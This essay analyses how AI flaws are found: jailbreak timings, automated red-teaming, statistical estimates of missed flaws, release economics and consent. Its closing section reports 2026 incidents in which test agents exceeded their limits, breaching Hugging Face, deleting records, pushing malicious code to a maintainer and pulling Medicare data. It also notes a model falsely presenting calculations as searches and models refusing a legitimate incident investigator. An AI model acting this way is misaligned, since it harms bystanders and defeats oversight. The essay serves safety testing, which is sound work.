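The UK AI Security Institute employs experts of this kind, and by December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The institute measured how long an expert needed to get answers to forbidden biological questions from two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed ten minutes with the earlier system and over seven hours with the later one, about 40 times as long.

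The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise "from minutes to several hours between model generations". That wording is generous, because the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended topics. The ten minutes also leave out the work of discovering the flaw, which had already been published. The expert had to develop a new attack for the later system, so the ratio of 40 compares different kinds of work.

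The comparison is still useful because a criminal could also have looked up the published flaw, and having to invent an attack will stop many criminals. But customers shouldn't assume that every developer has made this much progress. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Jailbreaks for requests outside biology were often much quicker.

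More recent times come from tests of whether OpenAI's models would help with hacking:

| System | Topic | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes, with a published flaw |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hacking | Often "within hours" |

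The GPT-5.5 time comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and that these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

The table covers safeguards for both biology and hacking, and testers' access also differed, so it does not show that the trend has stalled at about seven hours. For GPT-5.6, the institute's experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live labels from the classifiers. A criminal has none of this and would probably need longer. The institute (AISI) does not appear to have published a newer version of the biology comparison, but in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended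 systems.

### People against programs

Programs might take minutes to find flaws that take experts hours. Some of the evidence comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems and where automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Programs did best on tasks that involved searching through many possibilities. But on some puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

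But users chose their own method, and only 5.2% chose automation. Suppose a tenth of users are experts who succeed 70% of the time whichever method they use, and everyone else succeeds 45% of the time. If half the experts write programs and nobody else does, the automated success rate will be 70% and the manual rate about 46%. These rates are close to the actual ones, even though automation helps nobody in this invented example. Automation probably does help on Crucible, but we can't tell how much from the 22-point gap.

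The speed of manual solvers has a similar problem. It is measured only for those who succeeded, and people may turn to programs for the puzzles they have already failed to solve by hand.

AIRTBench, a 2025 test, had language models attempt 70 Crucible challenges without human help. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. On hard challenges, models were reportedly more than 5,000 times as fast as people, but the human times were calendar times, so they included sleep, jobs and weekends. For example, a model that takes five minutes is about 5,000 times as fast as a person who takes 17 days, but only 48 times as fast if the person spent four hours of that time on the puzzle. That is still a large advantage, and AI models have improved greatly since the test.

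On July 15, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an AI that attacks the company's own models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models*, 2026). It learned by attacking other models that were learning to defend themselves. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*).

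That comparison measures how many scenarios each side broke, not how quickly. Suppose people have a 13% chance of breaking a scenario in the tries they have time for. An equally skilled program that made 13 times as many independent tries would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.87^13). GPT-Red may well be more skilful too, but whether its advantage comes from skill or from more tries hardly matters to a developer, because a program can make the extra tries overnight.

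However, a program has to adapt to be useful against the newest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from programs that adjusted their attacks as they went. Attacks that relied on a fixed disguise almost never worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

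An automated search with more computing power doesn't necessarily find flaws sooner than a good expert. OpenAI ran a 700,000-hour automated search of GPT-5.6. The best universal jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, the UK institute's experts were finding universal jailbreaks in hours, though they had privileged access that shortened their search.

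Hours are also a poor measure of how much work a program does, because anyone with enough money can run 700 copies for one hour instead of one copy for 700 hours. The research organisation FAR.AI therefore measures what an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that in July attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

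GPT-5.6 thus held in one test and failed every round of another in the same summer. By the time FAR.AI published its results, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported. The tests also had different aims, as FAR.AI wanted to find out what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. For a company choosing a model, "held" means that the model withstood the attackers in that test, working with that test's budget.

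### From a find to a fix

Finding a flaw quickly does customers little good if the repair is slow. Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI dealt with everything they reported before the public launch on July 9, so no repair took more than 36 days. Microsoft took about four months to finish repairing EchoLeak, a flaw that outsiders reported in a product already on sale.

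The difference has causes besides diligence. Invited testers can talk directly to the people who maintain the safeguards, and everyone is working to a launch deadline, while a stranger's report has to get through triage first. The flaws also differed, since blocking a jailbreak with a filter is usually simpler than changing how several office programs work together.

It is also harder to measure how long a repair takes, because a developer can block one attack in days and leave the underlying weakness in place for years. After the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

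Anthropic left the classifiers in its public demo unchanged all week. Everyone therefore attacked the same target, which made it easier to measure how long finding a flaw took, without repairs affecting the result. On a live product, the company could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness. The person who succeeded near the end of the week might have lost their account before then.

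Repair time should also affect the order in which a developer uses these methods. It makes sense to start the attack programs as soon as there is a model to attack, since they need no recruiting and can run again after every change. Experts should get full access early too. Anthropic's private bounty lasted two months, and a developer that starts one of that length five weeks before launch will still be receiving reports after launch.

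## How much does each method miss?

A method can find its first flaw within hours and still miss most of the others. Coverage is the share of a system's flaws, or kinds of flaw, that a method finds. To calculate it, a developer would need to know how many distinct flaws the testers found and how many exist, and can't get either number from a count of successful attacks.

The public contests showed that one weakness can lead to many successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest in which a single attack template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with little changed except the request inside it. The developer might need only one fix to stop all of these attacks.

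*ASPIRE* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming of agents, measures this kind of repetition. It sorts successful attacks by harm, method and where the attacker planted the text. One of its measures amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen successes fall into different categories. If 100 successes are spread evenly over four categories, that chance is 75%. If 97 of them fall into one category, it is 6%. A low figure shows that the search keeps repeating itself, but the measure doesn't cover categories that nobody thought to list, so a search can score high and still miss them.

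Researchers also use "coverage" in a narrower sense, to mean the share of items on a list they wrote themselves for which an attack succeeded. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an attack program by how many of six threat categories it triggers. A program could get a perfect score by finding one flaw in each category while missing hundreds of others. Dziemian and colleagues report 100% coverage for Gemini 2.5 Pro because contestants broke all 37 scenarios at least once.

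### What a pilot will probably miss

Although nobody can list all of a product's flaws in advance, a developer can calculate how likely a test is to encounter a flaw of a given rarity. The formula is the same as for repeated attacks. A flaw that appears in a share *p* of sessions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of appearing at least once in *n* independent sessions.

Suppose 1,000 people in a pilot have 20 sessions each, and a flaw appears on average once in 100,000 sessions. The chance that the flaw appears at least once in the pilot's 20,000 sessions is 1 − 0.99999^20,000, or about 18%. If the public then has ten million sessions a day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day. For a 95% chance of seeing it before public release, the developer would need a pilot 15 times as large.

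If the product has 50 flaws this rare, the pilot will reveal about nine of them. After the developer fixes those, about 41 will remain.

A real pilot may well do worse, because one person's sessions resemble each other. Suppose the flaw affects only the one user in 5,000 who has connected a particular calendar program, and occurs in one in 20 of that user's sessions. The average rate is still one in 100,000, but the chance that the flaw appears during the pilot falls to 12%, because the pilot probably includes nobody with that calendar. Giving 20,000 people one session each would bring the chance back to 18%.

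People also have to notice the flaw and report it. In the original example, if only one in ten of the people who encounter it do so, the developer has a 2% chance of hearing about it.

This calculation doesn't work for attackers, because they deliberately create the conditions that trigger a flaw, which ordinary customers meet only by chance. A flaw that appears in one ordinary session in 100,000 may work half the time for somebody who knows how to trigger it. Developers can therefore use the calculation for accidents, such as Copilot summarising confidential emails, but not to predict how soon a criminal will find a way in.

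### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) explain in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that software engineers have borrowed this method, using independent inspectors in place of separate catches.

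Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 100 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 12). Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain unfound.

Even when teams are fully independent, luck affects how many of the same flaws they find. With these numbers, a 95% interval for the total number of flaws runs from roughly 75 to 145.

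Shared habits are a bigger problem because they make the estimate too low. Teams that have read the same research and try the same things first will find many of the same flaws. With 24 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 50 and only four flaws seem to remain, although the product hasn't changed.

Teams can also overlook the same areas. The original figures would be just as likely if the product had 100 flaws in the areas that both teams searched and another 200 in areas that neither searched. There would then be 242 unfound flaws, and the teams could not tell this from their lists.

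The estimate can also be too high. Two teams that divide the work between them will have little overlap in their findings, however thorough they are. With a language model, it is also often difficult to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. If staff treat two wordings of one attack as separate flaws, they will miss some of the overlap.

### Testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018) takes the comparison with ecology further in *STADS*, a study of fuzzers, which are programs that find bugs by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. He compares a fuzzer's user to a biologist surveying insects in a rainforest, who catches common species many times, a few rare ones once, and many others not at all. Each test input corresponds to one insect, and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

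The species seen only once are the most useful for estimating how many have been missed. If there are many of them, the biologist has probably missed many others. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of insects caught and *s* is the number of species seen exactly once.

Suppose pilot users send in 1,000 reports describing 60 different flaws, and 20 of those flaws appear in only one report each. About 2% of further reports should then describe something new. If ten other flaws appear in exactly two reports each, a standard formula from ecology (the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice) suggests that at least 20 flaws remain unseen. The pilot would then have found at most about 75% of the flaws, although those flaws would account for about 98% of further reports.

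Böhme checked estimates of this kind by running a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably little bias and became more accurate as the tests went on.

A fuzzer's discoveries show which flaws a machine is likely to hit. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to reports from real users, so a flaw on the sign-in screen counts for more than ten flaws in an obscure menu. The result, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, an estimate based on 25 reports was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. A developer running a single pilot could easily get an estimate that is too low.

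The method also needs a record of every time somebody encounters a flaw. A bounty that pays only for the first report tends to list each flaw once, so the formula would predict that every future report will be new. Contests have the opposite problem when a few people repeat one successful attack thousands of times, because this increases *n* but not *s*.

### Why a second group finds what the first did not

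Many flaws can remain in a system even when testers are finding fewer each week, as they usually do. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson and two co-authors worked out why.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) consider a large program with many bugs, some much rarer than others. A bug that affects a share *E* of random tests has a probability of about e^(−*Et*) of remaining after *t* tests, so the chance that any one bug remains falls exponentially. The program as a whole improves much more slowly, because testing removes the common bugs first and leaves the rare ones. Over a wide range, the failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total number of tests.

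Even that assumes random tests, but real testers concentrate on what they know. If a program has ten equal parts and a team tests only one, the team will see fewer and fewer failures as it runs out of bugs it is likely to find, while the other nine parts remain as flawed as before. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly.

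*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applies this to security and concludes that products need large public tests, since a big crowd is more likely to resemble the eventual users. Motivation also matters. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) argues that evaluators paid by a vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after release. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed Star Trek. Students in Germany, whom a test plan would probably not have included, could no longer watch it legally and put considerable energy into breaking the system.

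Rare flaws also favour attackers. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to turn up. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 0.1%.

The model doesn't fit AI systems exactly. It assumes that developers fix every bug they find and that the fixes last, but retraining an AI system can bring old flaws back. But one fix may also block a whole family of attacks, which would make progress faster than the model predicts.

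### The families that one person found

We can try both estimates on the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Four of its five broad attack families (groups of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios) came from one participant each, and Dziemian and colleagues traced the fifth to nine people.

If the contestants were divided at random into two teams, each team would typically have two of the four families that had only one contributor, and both would almost certainly have the fifth. Each team would then have three families, with one in common, so the overlap method estimates a total of nine (3 × 3 / 1), of which the contest found five. The Good-Turing method estimates that the next person to arrive with a broad attack would have about a 31% chance (4/13) of bringing a new family, because four of the 13 contributions were the only one to their family.

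These numbers are only rough, because they rest on five families. The organisers grouped attacks by wording, so if two people exploited the same weakness in different words, their attacks would count as two families, which makes the estimated total too high. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that contestants may also have relied on the same well-known techniques, which would make the estimate too low. Still, if the contest had found nearly every broad attack, more than one of the five families should have been discovered by several people.

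### Forecasting from small tests

Some researchers try to predict how often a model will misbehave after release without waiting to see the misbehaviour in a test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that *p* differs between requests. If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a forbidden answer, the chance of at least one such answer in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few unusually effective requests often account for much of the risk. The researchers measure the probabilities for a few hundred requests, take the ten highest, and plot them on a logarithmic scale, where they should lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to estimate how likely the most effective of many thousands of requests would be to produce a forbidden answer.

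Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of set-ups, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close. With an error of that size, a forecast of one in a million could mean a true risk of one in 100,000. The average error in the wider range was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

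*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes auditors' time. Jones and colleagues' method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also assume that attackers don't adapt and that requests after release resemble those in the test, assumptions that often fail with a determined attacker.

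Small probabilities of a harmful answer are hard to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to small open models without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked 10,000 times each. A tester who tried each request once would miss nearly all the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

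Drawing 10,000 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers make a less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading commercial models.

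OpenAI has tested its forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took old ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A second model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked real conversations in the same way after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

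The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did at least as well as the simulation in nine of the 20 categories.

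The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while falsely presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. In ten million conversations a day, that would be 3,520 cases instead of 170. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

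Simulations based on old conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't contain attacks that people will invent for the new model, or uses that its new tools will make possible.

### Which flaws escape which method

| Method | Flaws it tends to miss |
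|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release | Harms outside the threat model, and faults that depend on customers' own set-ups |
| Attack programs | Harms that the automatic judge doesn't recognise |
| Attack contests | Flaws outside the simulated scenarios, and faults that need no attacker |
| Bug bounties | Flaws outside the paid scope, attacks that seldom work, and flaws that take too long to find for the money |
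| Public use | Flaws that leave no visible trace, and those that only a deliberate attacker would trigger |
| Staged release | Rare flaws, and attacks that are not worth a criminal's time until there are more users |

More time doesn't fix most of these gaps. A bounty that excludes ordinary jailbreaks will still exclude them after five years. The main exception is rare flaws, which a larger pilot or a longer automated search is more likely to find.

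Combining methods helps most when they miss different flaws. Suppose three methods each miss half of a product's flaws. If their misses are independent, only one flaw in eight escapes all three. If all three rely on people with the same training who attack the same chat window, close to half may escape. A developer therefore has good reason to recruit testers who differ in knowledge, access and motive. Such testers will find few of the same flaws, so the overlap method will give a high estimate of the flaws that remain. A low estimate from testers who all think alike would be much less reliable.

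## Who bears the cost when people are testing without knowing it?

A larger pilot finds more rare flaws because more people run into them, and each of those people may lose a file, some money or an afternoon. Hired testers expect trouble and usually work with invented data. Unaware testers are users or bystanders who expose a flaw through their normal activity without being told they are part of a test. The customers who noticed Copilot summarising their confidential emails were unaware testers.

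### What discovery costs, and who pays

Finding a flaw and checking the report both take time. If the flaw does damage before the developer fixes it, somebody also loses data or money.

| Method | Who spends time finding flaws | Who checks reports | Who suffers before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release | Paid staff and specialists | Developer | Nobody outside, if the test is really closed |
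| Attack contests | Contestants, mostly unpaid | Organisers | Nobody outside, if the environment is really closed |
| Bug bounties | Hunters, unpaid unless the developer accepts the report | Developer | Mostly the developer, sometimes its customers |
| Staged release | Testers and early users | Developer | Early users |
| Public use | Users | Developer, after users complain | Users and the people they deal with |

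Developers pay for most repairs, but others have to do some of the cleanup. After the attack on Cline, programmers had to remove an unwanted AI agent from their own computers.

Most contestants in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge won nothing, but they had chosen to enter. Ordinary users haven't chosen to be testers, and nobody adds up what they lose. Suppose a flaw wastes ten minutes for each of 300,000 users. That is 50,000 hours, or $1 million at $20 an hour. If a $200,000 test would have found the flaw, skipping it saved the developer $200,000 but wasted $1 million worth of users' time.

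### Selling first and fixing later

Ross Anderson argued in a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the cost of failure. His best example is cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson also thought it was rational to release a product early and fix it later in markets where the first firm to attract customers tends to keep them.

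Suppose three more months of testing would cost an AI developer $2 million, and releasing the product without them would cost users $5 million in stolen data and lost time. If the developer bears a tenth of those losses, through refunds and lost business, early release saves it $2 million and costs it $500,000. The developer gains $1.5 million and its users lose $4.5 million, a combined loss of $3 million. The developer would have a financial reason to do the testing only if it bore more than 40% of the losses.

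But users also gain from having the product three months sooner. If that is worth $4 million to them, they lose only $500,000 overall, and early release leaves everyone together $1 million better off. It may still be unfair, because the people who enjoy the product early may not be the ones whose data is stolen.

Economists have studied this choice for ordinary software. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) point out that a patch costs about as much to produce for 1,000 customers as for a million. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model must pay to repair every car, but a software firm can spread the cost of a patch over all its customers. The firm therefore has an incentive to release a buggier product early and fix it once the market has grown.

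The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds, surprisingly, that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist's high price leaves it with fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patching. Early release with known bugs is therefore not enough to show that a firm is harming the public.

When Arora and colleagues added a competing firm in their 2003 version, the firm with the more valuable product released it earlier and with more initial bugs than a monopolist would, but also invested more in patching it. The leading AI developers seem to fit this pattern, since they compete closely and change their safeguards often.

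The comparison doesn't hold when a patch can't undo the harm. Once a stranger has a copy of somebody's medical records, a better filter won't get it back. A plan to fix a model later may also depend on research that nobody has done yet.

A developer's share of the losses also depends on who runs the software. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor bears more of the losses from defects when it runs the software itself than when customers run it on their own machines. Most leading AI models run on their developers' servers, so a developer soon bears some of the loss if a flaw crashes the service. But if an attacker hijacks an agent and steals a customer's files, the customer loses just as much no matter who runs the software.

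Customers who distrust a product can refuse to buy it, which shifts some of the loss to the developer, but a person who has only emailed one of those customers can't do this, even if the stolen file belongs to the sender.

### What "beta" and "research preview" tell people

In medical ethics, consent is valid only if people are sufficiently able to decide, sufficiently informed and free to refuse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A developer might argue that people who sign up for a "beta" or a "research preview" have accepted the risk, but this is a weaker standard.

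People learn little from the labels. "Beta" means that the product is unfinished, but the flaw could be a confusing menu or one that lets a stranger read the user's mail. Google kept the label on Gmail for about five years, and many people had probably stopped noticing it by the end. "Research preview" is no clearer. OpenAI used it in November 2022 for ChatGPT, which it opened to the public, while Anthropic used it in 2026 for a standard for controlling physical devices, which it opened to a first group of research labs and manufacturers.

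Studies of whether users understand these labels are hard to find, although one would be cheap to run. A developer could show some new users the words "research preview" and others a sentence about what an attacker might do, then compare how many in each group connect their bank account. Without such a study, developers are assuming that the label works as a warning.

Anthropic gave its first Claude in Chrome users much better information, including the attack success rate it had measured and the kinds of sites to avoid. Users still couldn't work out their own risk, because nobody knew how many attacks they would encounter, but they knew what kind of harm to expect and how to reduce it.

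The third requirement is a problem for workplace products. If an employer switches on an AI assistant for everyone, an employee who objects may have nobody to say no to.

Developers also have a reason to tell users less, because warnings can change how people use a system. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* (Pols, 2016) discusses the problem that people who take part in designing something may act strategically rather than openly. Similarly, users who have read a frank warning will keep an AI agent away from their bank, so the developer will learn little about how the agent behaves there. But a developer that leaves out the warning for this reason gets better data by putting its users in more danger. It could use hired testers and accounts with invented money instead.

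### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from each release "iterative deployment". In *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, the company said it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, and concluded that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making AI systems safer. Earlier that year, it argued that a gradual transition to more powerful AI would give people and institutions time to adapt and make rules.

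This argument is strong, and later evidence mostly supports its first step. Even OpenAI's simulated release of GPT-5.4 badly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour. A developer that waited another year would still see unexpected behaviour on the first day of release, possibly from a more powerful model.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts much of this reasoning. He begins with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can solve this. He recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching its effects and adjusting it.

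Unlike OpenAI, he treats this as an experiment on people, with obligations like those in medical research. He calls a technology experimental if people have had too little practical experience with it to assess its risks and benefits. He also quotes a European expert group that worried in 2007 about enrolling citizens in "experiments which are not called by name".

Van de Poel does not, however, require every person's consent. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and giving each of them a veto would let one person block a technology that benefits millions. It is also impossible to fully inform people about risks that nobody has discovered.

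These objections are strongest for shared risks, such as a nuclear meltdown. Van de Poel distinguishes these from largely individual risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen. An AI agent creates both kinds. Giving it access to a bank account mainly puts the user at risk, and the developer can easily ask the user about that. But the user's mailbox also contains messages from hundreds of other people, and the developer can't ask them.

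Van de Poel proposed 16 conditions for introducing new technology, to replace individual consent. He developed them by comparing three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code of the 1940s, and adapting their rules. The developer should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. It should contain harm, scale up deliberately and be willing to stop. The people affected should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Benefits and dangers should be distributed fairly, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should be compensated.

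The Claude in Chrome pilot does fairly well on this list, since Anthropic tested the extension first, started with 1,000 volunteers and warned them. Users could stop whenever they liked, but they had no formal say in when Anthropic widened access, and it would be hard to argue that any democratic body had approved the experiment.

The lack of public approval probably doesn't matter much for a test with 1,000 volunteers, and requiring a public hearing on every browser extension would be absurd. Van de Poel presents his conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, not as a checklist. Public approval becomes a more reasonable demand as a product reaches millions of people, many of whom have never heard that it has risks.

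Microsoft's problem with confidential emails fails even the first condition, because a routine test would have revealed it. OpenAI's argument justifies learning from customers only what a developer couldn't reasonably have learned without them, so it doesn't justify leaving customers to run a test that an engineer could have run before release.

A defender of rapid release could object that caution harms people too. Someone who would have used an AI model to understand a diagnosis never consented to the delay. This is a good objection to a blanket ban on experimental products, but a much weaker one to warning users about the risks or compensating those who are harmed, because these measures need not delay release much.

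Fairness is harder to achieve because early users meet most of the flaws, while later users get a safer product. Anthropic's pilot users were already paying for a subscription, so they were in effect paying to take part, though they did get the new feature first. People who never wanted the product get nothing in return for the risk they bear.

### The bystanders of 2026

In 2026, several organisations learned that AI agents had reached their systems during someone else's tests or research. All the agents had weaker safeguards than the public versions, and most were taking hacking tests. Developers and governments run these tests to find dangers before release, when any harm should fall on the tester.

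| Who was affected | When | Who noticed | When they were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | By July 21, after it had announced the intrusion itself |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by July 24 | From July 27 |
| People and projects on GitHub, during UK government tests | July 25 to 28, 2026 | The UK institute, and some of the people targeted | GitHub before the institute's report on August 4 |
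| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials.

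The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens, the codes that let their programs use the site. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this, that alone would take nearly 17,000 hours.

Other companies' safeguards made the investigation harder. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an openly available model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted security users.

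According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company disclosed its role the next day. These dates are consistent with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

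OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to have access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

The incident also affected bystanders other than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents copied some private data hosted on Hugging Face into a dataset that anyone could read. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It was notifying the owners and had found no wider damage to those services.

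#### The three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure

By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents by searching its own records. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, so at least 12 weeks passed before Anthropic tried to warn that organisation.

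In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained access to an organisation's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people described in those rows were bystanders to a test of an AI model they may never have used. In another incident, Claude's actions affected 15 outside computer systems, including one at a security company that Claude had not set out to attack.

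Anthropic told the affected organisations quickly once it knew. But two of them depended entirely on Anthropic to find the problem, and Anthropic searched only after its competitor had been embarrassed. That search missed the fourth incident, and the organisation affected had to wait from January until at least August to be told.

#### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute noticed its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents between July 25 and July 28, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

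In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. These people were doing safety work on a frontier AI model without knowing it, and the institute could not ensure that they would do it well.

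The institute notified GitHub before publishing its report, worked with it to inform the users the agents had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties. It found no resulting harm. But it acknowledges that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases and that the outcome depended on people being vigilant; a tired maintainer might have accepted the code.

#### The Medicare portal

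In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not to run a hacking test, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails released to parliament. On June 19, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, after analysts worked on it overnight. The prime minister's office and several security bodies heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

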